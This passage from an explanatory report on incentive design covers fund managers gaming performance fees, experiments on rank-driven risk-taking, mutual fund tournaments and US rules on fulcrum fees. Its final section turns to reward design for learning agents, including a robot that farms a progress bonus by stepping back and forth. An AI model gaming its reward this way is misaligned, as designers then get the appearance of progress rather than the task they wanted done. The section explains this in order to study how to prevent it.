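An investor may also be unable to tell which managers have skill. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, showed how hard it is to design pay that rewards skilled managers without attracting unskilled ones. An unskilled manager can copy a skilled manager's returns with high probability, without knowing how the skilled manager invests, by using options, which are contracts that pay out if a specified event happens.

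Suppose a skilled manager turns $100 into $105 every year without risk, and that cash earns no interest. An unskilled manager with $100 can sell options for $5 and promise the buyers $105 if some unlikely event occurs, such as a market crash. If the price is fair, the event has a probability of 5/105, or 4.8%. If it occurs, the fund loses everything. In the other 95.2% of years, the fund ends with $105 and looks exactly like the skilled manager's. The unskilled manager's mean result is $100, so the manager adds nothing on average, but still has a 1/1.05¹⁰, or about 61%, chance of reporting 5% every year for ten years.

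If both managers charge 20% of profits, the skilled one earns $1 a year and the unskilled one expects to earn 95 cents in the first year. The fee is about 0.95% of the expected final value in both cases. The abstract of *The Hedge Fund Game*, a working version of Foster and Young's paper, states the general result that without penalties for poor performance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much in fees, relative to expected gross returns, as the most skilled managers.

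Delaying the fees doesn't remove the problem. If the investor held back all fees for ten years and paid them only if the fund had never failed, the imitator would still have a 61% chance of collecting them. Foster and Young concluded that postponed bonuses and *clawbacks*, which require managers to return past bonuses after later losses, cannot prevent imitation unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

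The linear relative scheme doesn't separate the two managers well either. An investor who measures results as net returns might set M = 1, because a fund can lose everything. The skilled manager's expected share of the new money is then 0.5 + 0.05/4, or 51.25%, and the imitator gets almost as much.

### Deposits that exclude the weaker manager

An investor could require each manager to pay a deposit and forfeit it if the fund makes a loss. Lagziel and Lehrer explain why this fails with an example in which the same two managers each manage $100 and charge 0.5% of the final value.

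- The skilled manager expects a fee of 52.5 cents. It never loses its deposit C, but it could have earned 5% on that money. It therefore takes part only if 0.05C is below 52.5 cents, that is, if C is below $10.50.
- The imitator expects a fee of 50 cents and loses its deposit with a probability of 4.8%. It too takes part only if C is below $10.50.

The deposit therefore deters both managers or neither. The skilled manager is less likely to lose it but gives up more investment income by posting it, and these two effects offset each other.

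Under Lagziel and Lehrer's transferable deposits, the manager with the worse result loses part of its deposit to the other. If a skilled manager and an imitator each deposit $20.50, the skilled manager gives up $1.025 in income on its deposit but expects to gain 51.25 cents from the imitator's, for a net cost of 51.25 cents. The imitator expects to lose the same 51.25 cents. Since the skilled manager expects a fee of 52.5 cents, it expects to gain 1.25 cents by taking part. The imitator expects a fee of only 50 cents, so it stays out to avoid an expected loss of 1.25 cents.

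The deposit must lie between $20 and $21 to have this effect. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that the investor can make some error in setting it and needs to know only the average of the managers' expected returns. But the margin is small at this fee. If the skilled manager can earn only 4%, the deposit must be between $25 and $26, and at $20.50 the imitator takes part. If the skilled manager can earn 6%, the range is $16.67 to $17.67. A deposit of $20.50 then makes competition unprofitable for both managers, and either might end up alone in the market.

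With more than two managers, the investor also needs a large enough gap between those she wants to keep and those she wants to exclude. When a weak manager joins, the average falls, which reduces everyone's penalty for a poor result. Suppose the managers' expected returns decline in equal steps from the best to the worst. Lagziel and Lehrer find that if returns can range from −50% to 50%, no deposit reliably excludes everyone below a chosen manager. If returns can range only from −25% to 25%, the investor can find a deposit that does so, whichever manager she chooses as the cutoff. She could narrow the range by judging managers over a shorter period.

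In the model of Makarov and Plantin (2015), *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, managers may give up profitable strategies and take on hidden risks of large losses, because these risks temporarily make them look more skilled. Impatient managers are more likely to do this. Instead of using deposits, Makarov and Plantin design long-term contracts that prevent it by making payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance.

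### Pay that depends on recent results

Investors who can't observe skill often judge managers by their recent record, and this affects how hard managers work from year to year. In the main model of *Performance Cycles* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2023), a manager's reward in each period depends on the sum of the manager's current and previous outputs. Each extra unit of this sum adds less to the reward than the last, and each extra unit of output takes more effort than the last.

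After a very good year, the manager already has a high sum, so further output is worth less and it works less hard. The year after that, its previous output is low, so it has more to gain from effort. Lagziel and Lehrer proved that the best strategy is to alternate between working above and below a steady level, with swings that gradually die out, even when the manager has full control over its output.

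For example, suppose that a manager produces Q this year at a cost of Q²/2 and receives a reward of (280/11)s − s²/2, where s is the sum of this year's and last year's outputs. Suppose also that it values next year's payoff at five-sixths of this year's. Its steady output is then 10, and any deviation from 10 is followed the next year by one 40% as large in the opposite direction. If it produced 15 last year, its next four outputs are 8, 10.8, 9.7 and 10.1. An investor who saw the fall from 15 to 8 might wrongly conclude that the manager had lost its skill or that the first result had been luck. If the reward rose by the same amount for every extra unit of s, the manager would have no reason to vary its effort.

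Lagziel and Lehrer also consider a reward based on the manager's whole past record, with older results counting for less. Effort then moves steadily towards its long-run level instead of alternating. But a manager with a strong record can rely on it and work less. Lagziel and Lehrer find that incentives are strongest when the reward doesn't depend on earlier results. An investor who uses a longer record to judge skill therefore gives the manager less reason to work hard now.

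## Laboratory experiments on pay by rank and relative results

Most theories so far assume that agents calculate their expected pay and care about little else. In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign real people to different pay rules and compare their choices. Most experiments on pay by rank measure how much risk people take. More risk hurts a risk-neutral principal only when the riskier asset has the lower mean, as in the two-bond example.

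### Money and rank

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, gave 252 finance professionals and 432 students an investment task with eight periods. In each period, participants divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% and a risky one with a mean return of 3.6% and a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow at the safe rate and put up to 200% of their money in the risky asset. They worked in groups of six, under one of three sets of rules:

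- *Baseline:* participants earned their final wealth and learned nothing about one another.
- *Ranking:* the pay was the same, but after each period participants saw an anonymous table of the group's wealth and ranks.
- *Tournament:* participants saw the same table, and their final rank determined their pay. The top three received 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the group's total wealth, and the other three got nothing.

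Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of seeing one's rank, and comparing the last two shows the effect of tying pay to it. Professionals started with €90 and students with €30, and each participant had a 20% chance of receiving what they earned.

The January 2016 draft of the paper, which covers 204 professionals, gives the average portion each group put in the risky asset. The last two columns show the estimated effects relative to the baseline, in percentage points and adjusted for earlier returns, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors.

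| | Baseline | Ranking | Tournament | Effect of ranking | Effect of tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 87.8% | 104.1% | 110.8% | 19 (0 to 38) | 24 (4 to 43) |
| Students | 74.0% | 76.9% | 104.5% | 6 (−6 to 18) | 33 (21 to 45) |

Students took much more risk only when money depended on rank. Among professionals, the table of ranks seemed to account for most of the increase in risk-taking, and tying money to rank as well made no significant difference.

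But the average effect of ranking on professionals was no longer significant in a larger sample. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data behind the 2018 article, which include 180 professionals in the baseline and ranking groups. It estimated average risk at 97.0% in the baseline group and 104.4% in the ranking group. The 2018 article also reports that tournament pay raised professionals' average risk, but the effect is probably smaller than 24 points relative to this higher baseline.

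The more lasting result is that professionals who had fallen behind took more risk. In the draft, those who could see the ranking put 5.7 percentage points more in the risky asset for each place further down (standard error 1.7). The bottom three invested between 116% and 120%, about 30 points more than baseline professionals who held the same ranks without knowing it. Under tournament pay, the increase was 7.8 points per place for professionals and 10.5 for students. Lagziel and Lehrer's model has no such effect, because it covers a single period in which nobody starts behind.

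Professionals may respond to a ranking without prizes because they care more than students about winning. On average, they rated the importance of being the best at what they do at 5.57 out of 7, against 4.84 for students. Among professionals, each extra point on this scale went with 10.6 percentage points more in the risky asset (standard error 2.8), although this is only a correlation. Lindner and colleagues found that students also responded to rank when it was made public. The students took more risk if they knew the experimenters would announce the winner or loser of each group, while the announcement made little difference to professionals.

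The participants were investing for themselves, but if the money had belonged to a risk-neutral principal, the extra risk would have benefited her. She would have wanted 200% in the risky asset, because it had the higher mean return. Tournament pay brought the professionals closer to that allocation than the baseline group's linear pay did, and raised their mean return from about 3.3% to 3.8% per period. A risk-neutral person on linear pay would have borrowed as much as possible. These participants didn't, so they were not the risk-neutral agents of Lagziel and Lehrer's main proofs.

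A risk-averse principal might see it differently. Suppose she values a portfolio at its mean return minus A/2 times its variance, where a larger A means a stronger dislike of risk. Her ideal portion in the risky asset is then

0.021/(A × 0.159²),

which is about 83% if A is 1 and 28% if A is 3. Moving from 87.8% to 110.8% costs her the equivalent of 0.09 percentage points of certain return per period in the first case and 1.25 points in the second. The same change in behaviour can therefore be a gain, a trivial loss or a serious one, depending on the principal.

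### Investing for real clients

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, tested whether professionals also respond to rank when they invest for someone else. They recruited 805 finance professionals in the United States and 32 clients, who put up $25,789.50 of their own money and agreed to bear any losses.

The computer randomly assigned each professional a rank from 1 to 6, with starting wealth that fell in equal steps from $54 to $31.50. The professional then chose between a sure gain of $2.25 and a lottery that won $9 with probability 0.75 and lost $18 with probability 0.25. The lottery's mean was also $2.25. The sure gain covered half the gap to the next rank, while a lottery win covered two ranks. Everyone saw the ranking, but it had no effect on pay.

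One group invested for themselves. Two others invested for clients and earned the same amount as the client, and one of these saw a reminder of the client on every decision screen. A fourth group also saw the reminder but received a flat $45. The table shows estimates from Kirchler and colleagues' statistical model of how often professionals in first and last place chose the lottery. In the last column, a positive coefficient means lower-ranked professionals chose the lottery more often.

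| Whose money and what pay | First place | Last place | Rank coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money, linear pay | 45% | 67% | 0.111 (0.028) |
| Client's money, linear pay | 47% | 62% | 0.078 (0.030) |
| Client's money, linear pay, reminder | 53% | 66% | 0.066 (0.029) |
| Client's money, flat pay, reminder | 58% | 62% | 0.022 (0.028) |

So linear pay didn't stop low-ranked professionals from gambling more often with their clients' money. Flat pay may have weakened the response to rank, but the difference from linear pay with the same reminder was not significant (p = 0.30). Flat pay didn't make professionals more cautious, since those in first place chose the lottery slightly more often than under linear pay.

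The two options had the same mean return, so the lottery cost the clients nothing on average, and even a slight wish for a higher rank could lead a professional to choose it. Together, the clients got back $27,121.50. The experiment doesn't show whether professionals would give up any of a client's mean return for a better rank, as the firms in the two-bond example do.

Professionals may have been responding to wealth rather than rank, since those in last place also started with the least money. Kirchler and colleagues argue that people usually take less risk when they have less money, so wealth should have worked against their result. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024), in *Skill, effort, luck*, give a reason to doubt this. People in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than those in first when effort or skill determined both rank and starting money, and 11.34 points more when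 luck determined them. But when Krull and colleagues made rank independent of starting money, money accounted for most of the difference. This objection applies less to the 2018 experiment because people in its baseline group also grew richer and poorer, but without seeing their ranks, and those who fell behind did not take significantly more risk.

Under the linear relative scheme, an agent can tell from its share whether it beat the average of the others. If professionals do care about rank for its own sake, the agent's wish to avoid falling behind acts like a commission on the riskier asset, and may outweigh the scheme's incentive when that incentive is small.

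### Paying more than an asset is worth

Some asset-market experiments come closer to showing a real loss. Participants trade an asset that pays a random dividend in each period, and they know the probabilities, so they can work out its intrinsic value. If the average dividend is 24 cents and ten dividends remain, the asset is worth $2.40. Anyone who pays $3 and holds it to the end loses 60 cents on average.

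In *Asset markets*, James and Isaac (2000) paid all the traders in such a market for doing better than average. Prices moved away from intrinsic value, even among experienced traders. However, the experiment also changed the information that traders received, so the result doesn't separate the effect of money from the effect of comparison with other traders.

In a follow-up, *Boundaries of the Tournament Pricing Effect in Asset Markets*, Isaac and James (2003) replicated the result and tried two remedies. Adding a penalty for poor performance did not necessarily remove the mispricing. Putting only half the traders on tournament pay largely removed it, perhaps because the other half could profit by selling when the price was too high. If so, a principal's pay rule may do less damage in a market where most other traders work under different rules.

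*League-Table Incentives and Price Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2011) tested a rule closer to the one Lagziel and Lehrer had in mind, under which traders with high short-term returns attracted a larger share of new money. The rule had only a mild effect when prices were already close to intrinsic value, but it made mispricing much worse in markets prone to bubbles.

These experiments also allow traders' purchases to raise the price of an asset, which Lagziel and Lehrer's model does not. While the price is rising, a trader who holds an overvalued asset reports a better return than one who avoids it. If the principal measured returns at market prices, the linear relative scheme might not solve this problem, because it would reward the same paper gains.

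### Letting investors move their money

In all these experiments, the experimenter set the reward rule, but in *Competition in Portfolio Management* (2015), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let investors choose their managers. About a hundred people took part over six weeks. Investors spread their assets among managers from a list of 32, and each manager earned a fixed fraction of the fund's size, much like the firms in Lagziel and Lehrer's model.

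Asparouhova and colleagues' theory predicts that managers will compete by offering extreme portfolios, each of which pays off in only one state of the economy, such as a boom or a recession. An investor can then combine these portfolios to suit her taste for risk. The experimental results broadly agreed with the theory, and money flowed to managers whose portfolios were closer to this pattern.

A manager's risky portfolio therefore does not necessarily hurt a client who knows what it contains and can balance it with another portfolio. The principal in Lagziel and Lehrer's model cannot balance it this way because she sees only the returns.

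Investors also moved money to managers with better recent results, which the theory did not predict. Nobody had promised to reward past returns, so managers may face a form of relative pay even when no principal has announced one. As money became concentrated in a few funds, market prices fitted the theory less well. Because all managers earned the same kind of fee, the experiment cannot show how a different fee would have changed their choices.

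### How to test the linear relative scheme

None of these experiments used the linear relative scheme. The closest was the linear pay in Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, which depended only on a participant's own result.

A direct test could use the two bonds from the original example. Pairs of participants would invest for a client and divide $40 according to their net returns. Under winner-takes-all, a participant whose rival holds the safe bond would expect to gain $4 by choosing the risky one. Under the linear relative scheme with M = 0.051, the same choice would cost $3.80. The incentives are opposite and almost equal in size, so a difference in behaviour would be easy to interpret. A third group could be paid only on their own results, with the same $3.80 incentive to choose the safe bond. To separate the effect of rank from that of money, the experimenter could show half the pairs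 in each group who was ahead after every round and tell the others nothing until the end.

With one choice per participant, an experiment with about 95 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of one group and 60% of the other chose the risky bond. Repeated choices would give more data, but the choices of paired participants who saw each other's results would no longer be independent.

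The two-bond market is an easy test for the linear relative scheme, because the safe bond also has the higher mean. A harder test would offer participants a choice between a sure 5% and an asset that returned 12% or nothing with equal probability. A risk-neutral client would want both participants to hold the risky asset, because its mean return is 6%. With M = 0.12, a participant who chose it while the rival stayed safe would get $25.83 or $15.83 with equal probability, instead of a sure $20. Someone who felt losses twice as strongly as gains would refuse, so two such participants would both stay with the safe asset. But if the rival held the risky asset, the same person would want to hold it too, because identical results guarantee each of them $20. It is therefore an equilibrium for two such people to hold the same asset, whether safe or risky, and the experiment would show which one they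 choose.

Random assignment would make it fairly certain that the pay rule caused any difference, but the conditions would still be very different from a fund manager's. The professionals in the 2016 draft earned an average of €54 in a 45-minute session, and their choices had no effect on their careers. They also knew the risky asset's mean and standard deviation. An experimenter could at least limit what the client knows about the assets by showing her only a few past returns before asking her to choose M herself.

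## Evidence from investment funds

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, compete under a kind of reward scheme. Most charge a percentage of the money they manage, typically 0.25% to 0.60% a year according to *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks in the magazine strategy+business. A fund company therefore earns more when investors move money into its funds. Nobody announces in advance how much money a given return will attract, so researchers estimate it by comparing each fund's past returns with its later *flow*, the money investors add less the money they withdraw. Economists call the result the *flow-performance relation*.

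### Why the shape of the curve matters

Brown and Starks report from earlier research that successful funds attracted most of the new money, while the assets of unsuccessful funds stayed about the same. Economists call this relationship between performance and new money *convex*, meaning that its curve is flat for losers and steep for winners. It can make a bad gamble profitable for a fund manager.

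Suppose a $100 million fund gains $2 million of new money for each percentage point by which it beats the average fund, but loses only $500,000 for each point by which it falls short. The fund expects to match the average, but it could instead take a gamble that is equally likely to add 5 points to its return or subtract 8. The gamble lowers its mean return by 1.5 points, which costs its existing investors $1.5 million on average. But the fund gains $10 million of new money if the gamble succeeds and loses $4 million if it fails, an average gain of $3 million. Its assets therefore grow by $1.5 million on average, and its fees grow with them.

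A fund that is already 20 points ahead or behind has no such motive, because the curve is straight over the whole range that the gamble can reach. The incentive to gamble therefore depends on a fund's position before the year ends, so researchers can look for it in how funds change their risk during the year.

### Changes in risk late in the year

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each calendar year as a tournament in which a fund was a winner if its midyear return was above the median and a loser if it was below. They then divided the volatility of each fund's returns in the later part of the year by its volatility in the earlier part, and classed this ratio as high or low relative to the median for all funds. If midyear position had no effect on risk, each of the four combinations (winner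 or loser, high or low ratio) would contain about a quarter of the funds. Instead, losers tended to raise their volatility more than winners did. In their magazine article on 1980 to 1991, Brown and Starks add that the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of that period.

This method counts funds, so it measures how often losers raised their risk more than winners, but not by how much. A loser whose ratio is slightly above the median counts as much as one that doubled its volatility. The method also can't distinguish losers raising their risk from winners reducing theirs.

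Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated the curve relating a fund's returns to the new money it attracts, using growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. According to Roche and Sahuguet (2022), in *Strategic Asset Allocation under Peer Group Benchmarks*, the curve for top-performing funds is flat up to a threshold and then rises sharply. Chevalier and Ellison used the curve to work out whether a fund with a given return so far would attract more money by raising or lowering its risk. They then compared each fund's shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would attract more money. Because managers choose their holdings, this test doesn't depend on estimating volatility from a few months of returns. Orphanides (1997), in *Compensation Incentives and Risk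 Taking Behavior*, used a different method on the same two types of fund from 1976 to 1993, and also concluded that incentive pay had a substantial influence on risk.

The 1996 study's weak point was its volatility estimates. A standard deviation calculated from five monthly returns has a typical error of about 35%, even if the returns are independent and normally distributed. With 105 daily returns, the error is about 7%. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns, and the difference between winners and losers disappeared. He traced the monthly result to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. If the correlation between successive days is 0.1, monthly returns are about 9% more volatile than the daily figures imply, so a change in this correlation during the year can look like a change in risk.

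Busse's article didn't settle the matter. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) cites Goriaev and co-authors, who found that autocorrelation distorts monthly tests less than daily ones. Other researchers found that losing funds raised their risk more in some years and winning funds in others.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their model, several funds compete for a single prize and can change their risk halfway through. The leader can then either lock in its lead by taking no further risk or keep gambling. The table shows the leader's chance of finishing first if its rivals are level with one another and take as much risk as they can. It assumes independent, normally distributed returns, and measures the lead in standard deviations of a rival's remaining return.

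| Lead | Number of rivals | Leader takes no further risk | Leader takes as much risk as its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 63% |

A fund that leads a single rival should always protect its lead, but a small lead over two rivals isn't worth protecting because one of them will probably be lucky enough to overtake it. A test that only separates winners from losers would not detect this difference.

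Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily US data from 1999 to 2022, comparing funds with others of the same style. They defined leaders as funds above the 80th percentile at the end of June, since funds in that range attract markedly more money. Leaders reduced their annualized volatility by 0.421 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. A fund 10% ahead of the 80th percentile reduced its volatility by 6.31%, and leaders cut their risk more when the lead was measured later in the year. These results fit the model, but funds at the bottom also reduced their volatility, by 0.337 percentage points, although the model predicts they will take as much risk as possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds feared dismissal.

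On average, leading funds reduced their volatility by only 0.084 points more than trailing funds did. Trailing funds still became riskier relative to leading funds, as Brown and colleagues found, but here it was because the leading funds took less risk.

### Whether the curve is really curved

Most of these studies assume that flows are convex. Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the convexity comes from the way researchers measure flows. Researchers usually measure *fractional flow*, a fund's net new money divided by its existing assets. They then estimate one curve for all funds, although investors respond more strongly to some funds than to others.

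This can produce a curve from straight lines. Suppose, for example, that each point of return above or below the average changes a "slow" fund's assets by 1% and a "fast" fund's by 3%. Suppose also that fast funds happen to make up a quarter of the funds that trail the average by 10 points and three-quarters of those that lead it by 10 points.

| Return relative to average | Flow to slow funds | Flow to fast funds | Portion of fast funds | Average flow |
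|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | −10% | −30% | 25% | −15% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| +10 points | +10% | +30% | 75% | +25% |

No fund in the example faces a convex curve, and none can attract money on average by taking a fair gamble, even though the average fund seems to gain 25% for a good year and lose only 15% for an equally bad one.

Spiegel and Zhang found that the convex relationship between fractional flows and performance largely disappears once they allow for differences between funds. When they measured flows as changes in a fund's market share, which these differences distort less, the relationship was linear.

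Market share is also the measure closest to Lagziel and Lehrer's theory, in which agents compete for shares of a fixed sum. If market share rises in a straight line with returns, investors as a group already use something like the linear relative scheme. A fund company that cares only about its expected share would then want the highest mean return, as in the proof for that scheme. It wouldn't matter that the line is steeper for some funds than for others, as long as it slopes upwards for each.

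Measured by market share, losing funds that kept their assets were still punished if the market grew. For example, if a fund's assets stay at $10 billion while the market grows from $100 billion to $120 billion, its share falls from 10% to 8.3%.

Flows measured in shares can still be nonlinear, even though the changes sum to zero. If ten funds start with equal shares and only the best one gains, it can gain nine percentage points while each of the others loses one, which makes the reward strongly convex. Even with two funds, where one fund's gain always equals the other's loss, the reward can jump, as it does under winner-takes-all.

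Researchers still dispute whether the relation between flows and performance is a straight line. Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, separated the money that investors put into funds from the money they took out. New sales responded strongly to good performance and withdrawals to poor performance, so the curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Contrary to Spiegel and Zhang, they found a similar shape when they measured flows as changes in market share. On such a curve, a fund somewhat above the middle can gain from a gamble, but a fund somewhat below it has reason to play safe. That would fit the caution of trailing funds in Chen and colleagues' data, though fear of dismissal would also explain it.

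### The law on performance fees

A fund can also pay its *adviser*, the company that manages it, directly for performance. US law restricts such fees because Congress feared that they would encourage gambling. A 1940 Senate report called them "heads I win, tails you lose" arrangements, according to *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally banned advisers from taking a share of a client's gains, but exempted contracts with registered funds.

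The SEC later examined how funds used this exception, and its staff report *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992) gives the figures. Of 137 funds with performance fees, 48 paid a bonus for good results with no penalty for bad ones, and another 45 offered potential rewards much larger than the penalties, so about two-thirds of the arrangements were lopsided. In 1970 Congress extended the ban to registered funds, but allowed them to use fulcrum fees.

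U.S. law (*15 USC 80b5*) requires such a fee to rise and fall in proportion to the fund's performance relative to a suitable index of securities prices or another measure approved by the SEC. The adviser earns a base fee when the fund matches the index. For example, suppose a $1 billion fund pays a base fee of 0.5% of its assets, or $5 million, and adds or subtracts 2% of the dollar amount by which it beats or trails the index. The adviser then earns $6 million if the fund beats the index by 5 percentage points and $4 million if it trails by 5 points.

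An adviser with no special skill can always make its fund's return differ from the index's by betting against the index. The table shows the adviser's expected fee if it is equally likely to win or lose such a bet.

| Size of the bet | Fulcrum fee | Bonus with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 5 points either way | $5.0 million | $5.5 million |
| 10 points either way | $5.0 million | $6.0 million |

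The law requires the fee to change proportionally as well as symmetrically, so it resembles the linear relative scheme with an index in place of the other agents. But since 1985 the SEC has allowed advisers to charge other performance fees to clients whom it considers wealthy and experienced enough to bear the risks. In a March 2026 notice, also called *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026), the SEC said it intended to raise the thresholds for inflation, from $1.1 million to $1.4 million under the adviser's management or from $2.2 million to $2.7 million in net worth.

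The 1970 amendment was close to an experiment because it forced some funds to change their fees. In *Performance fee contract change and mutual fund risk*, Golec and Starks (2004) compared these funds with a random selection of funds without performance fees and with funds whose performance fees already met the new rule. The affected funds changed their risk after the ban, and their choices differed from those of both comparison groups in ways that Golec and Starks could predict from the change in fees. All the funds faced the same stock market, so market conditions alone don't easily explain the difference.

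The affected funds also lost shareholders and assets around the same time, while the other funds changed little or grew. This complicates the result, because a fund that has to sell shares to repay departing investors may end up with a riskier or safer portfolio for reasons unrelated to its fee.

### Managers' own contracts

The rule on fulcrum fees covers what a fund pays its adviser, but not how the adviser pays its employees. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2012), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, found that more than 95% of managers received a salary and a bonus, and about three-quarters had explicit incentives based on performance. *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, a study of 3,265 US stock funds, points out that such contracts are typically one-sided, because managers earn more for beating the benchmark but aren't penalized for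 falling short. A fund can therefore pay its adviser a symmetric fee while the person who picks the shares is paid under a convex contract.

In Brown and Starks's example of such a bonus, a manager whose fund finishes in the top quarter of its peer group gets an extra 100% of salary, one in the next quarter gets 50%, and one in the bottom half gets nothing. A manager in the bottom half near the end of the year has little to lose by gambling. But Ma, Tang and Gómez found that employers judged performance over about three years on average. The last five months make up 42% of a one-year contest but only 14% of a three-year one, so a late gamble has less effect on the bonus. This weakens the case for treating each calendar year as a separate tournament, at least as far as managers' contracts are concerned.

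Managers also want to keep their jobs. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely to lose theirs if their fund's risk differed from the average for its type. Younger managers also took less risk through their own choice of shares than older managers did, and held portfolios more like those of other funds. Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, class both flows and career concerns as implicit incentives, distinct from the explicit ones in contracts. Managers respond to all these incentives at once, so it is hard to attribute a change in risk to any one of them.

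According to Roche and Sahuguet, investors increasingly judge a fund against similar funds instead of a market index. They modelled a one-sided fee based on this comparison, in which the better-performing of two managers earns a fraction of the difference between their returns and the other earns nothing. In every equilibrium in which neither manager randomizes, the two make opposite bets, each as large as their borrowing limit allows.

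Suppose shares rise 10% with probability 0.6 and fall 10% with probability 0.4, and cash earns no interest. With enough borrowing, a manager can turn each dollar into $2 if shares rise and nothing if they fall, or make the opposite bet. The bet on a rise returns an average of $1.20 per dollar, and the bet on a fall returns 80 cents. A risk-neutral principal would want both managers to bet on a rise. But they would then always tie and neither would earn a fee, so one of them bets on a fall. This reduces the principal's average return, before fees, from $1.20 per dollar to $1.00.

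Real mutual funds can borrow far less than this, so their bets would be smaller, but the managers would still take opposite sides. Under the linear relative scheme, a manager who bet on a fall would lose as much when shares rose as they gained when shares fell. Since a rise is more likely, both managers would bet on a rise. Roche and Sahuguet also found that managers choose more extreme bets when they have more competitors or must beat a higher-ranked fund to earn the fee. They knew of no study that had tested these predictions on real funds.

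### How investors differ from the principal in the theory

Lagziel and Lehrer's principal commits to a rule before the agents choose, but investors can decide how to respond after they see the results. Harvey and Liu (2018) found that investors respond less to performance in periods when funds' returns differ widely. A one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of returns was associated with an 11% to 17% fall in the sensitivity of flows to performance. Harvey and Liu attribute this to unskilled managers passing more easily for skilled ones when luck strongly affects returns.

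The total amount of money that funds compete for also varies. *Common Fund Flows* (2021) shows that flows to different funds have a significant common component, so money often enters or leaves many funds at the same time. When money is leaving, a fund can gain market share and still lose assets. Investors also look beyond reported returns. *Which Factors Matter to Investors?* (Barber, Huang and Odean, 2014) finds that they pay most attention to market risk when they assess a manager. If investors discount gains that came only from holding riskier shares in a rising market, taking that risk attracts less money than a curve based on raw returns suggests.

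In Lagziel and Lehrer's model, all agents are equally able, but real investors may move their money to a successful fund because they expect its manager to do well again. A steep flow-performance relation could then be a sensible way to find skilled managers, even if it also encourages others to gamble or imitate them. The flows alone don't reveal whether investors are finding skill or rewarding luck.

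The assets a manager could have bought instead are the hardest thing to observe. Holdings and returns can show that a fund changed its risk, but not that it passed up an asset with a higher mean return, as the firms do in the two-bond example. Researchers could get better evidence by studying managers who run two funds under different fee rules. Each manager would have much the same information and assets available for both funds, so a lasting difference in mean returns would be easier to attribute to the fees.

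## Reward design for learned agents: proofs and experiments

A designer who trains a computer program with rewards has a problem much like the principal's. In *reinforcement learning*, a program, called an agent, tries actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward after each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The result is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The designer chooses the reward but not the policy, as the principal chooses the reward scheme but not the firms' assets.

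In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such a reward to an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every situation. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, the robot gains nothing by going around it. An employment contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but an employee would know from law and custom not to break it, and a robot lacks that background unless someone builds it in.

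Like *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, several proofs about learned or programmed agents concern whether one reward rule can work across many environments or policies. Lagziel and Lehrer don't draw this comparison. Their agents are firms that already know the market, whereas a learning program starts without that knowledge.

### Bonuses that never change the best policy

A program that earns a reward only at its goal may take a long time to find it, so designers often add small bonuses for progress. These can backfire. Suppose a robot starts three steps from its goal and gets one point for every step towards it. The robot can step back and forth forever, earning a point every second step. If it also loses a point for every step away, stepping back and forth earns nothing overall, and the robot earns exactly three points by any route to the goal.

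Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this idea in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They gave each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and set the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor (a reward one step later counts γ times as much). For environments with finitely many states, they proved two things:

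- If a bonus has this form, the policies that are best with it are exactly those that are best without it, whatever the original reward and whatever the actions do.
- If a bonus doesn't have this form, there is some original reward and some set of effects of the actions for which no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it.

The first part holds because each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts, so the bonuses cancel along any path. In an endless task with γ below 1, only −Φ(start) remains, which the agent cannot change.

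Like the impossibility theorem for markets, this result concerns a rule that has to work in every environment. The safe bonuses resemble a constant share, because every policy collects the same total. But a constant share gives the principal no way to motivate agents, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell add their bonus to a reward that already favours the right policy, and the bonus only makes that policy easier to find. Their theorem also covers only one agent and needs no limit on rewards.

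### When improving a proxy can never harm the goal

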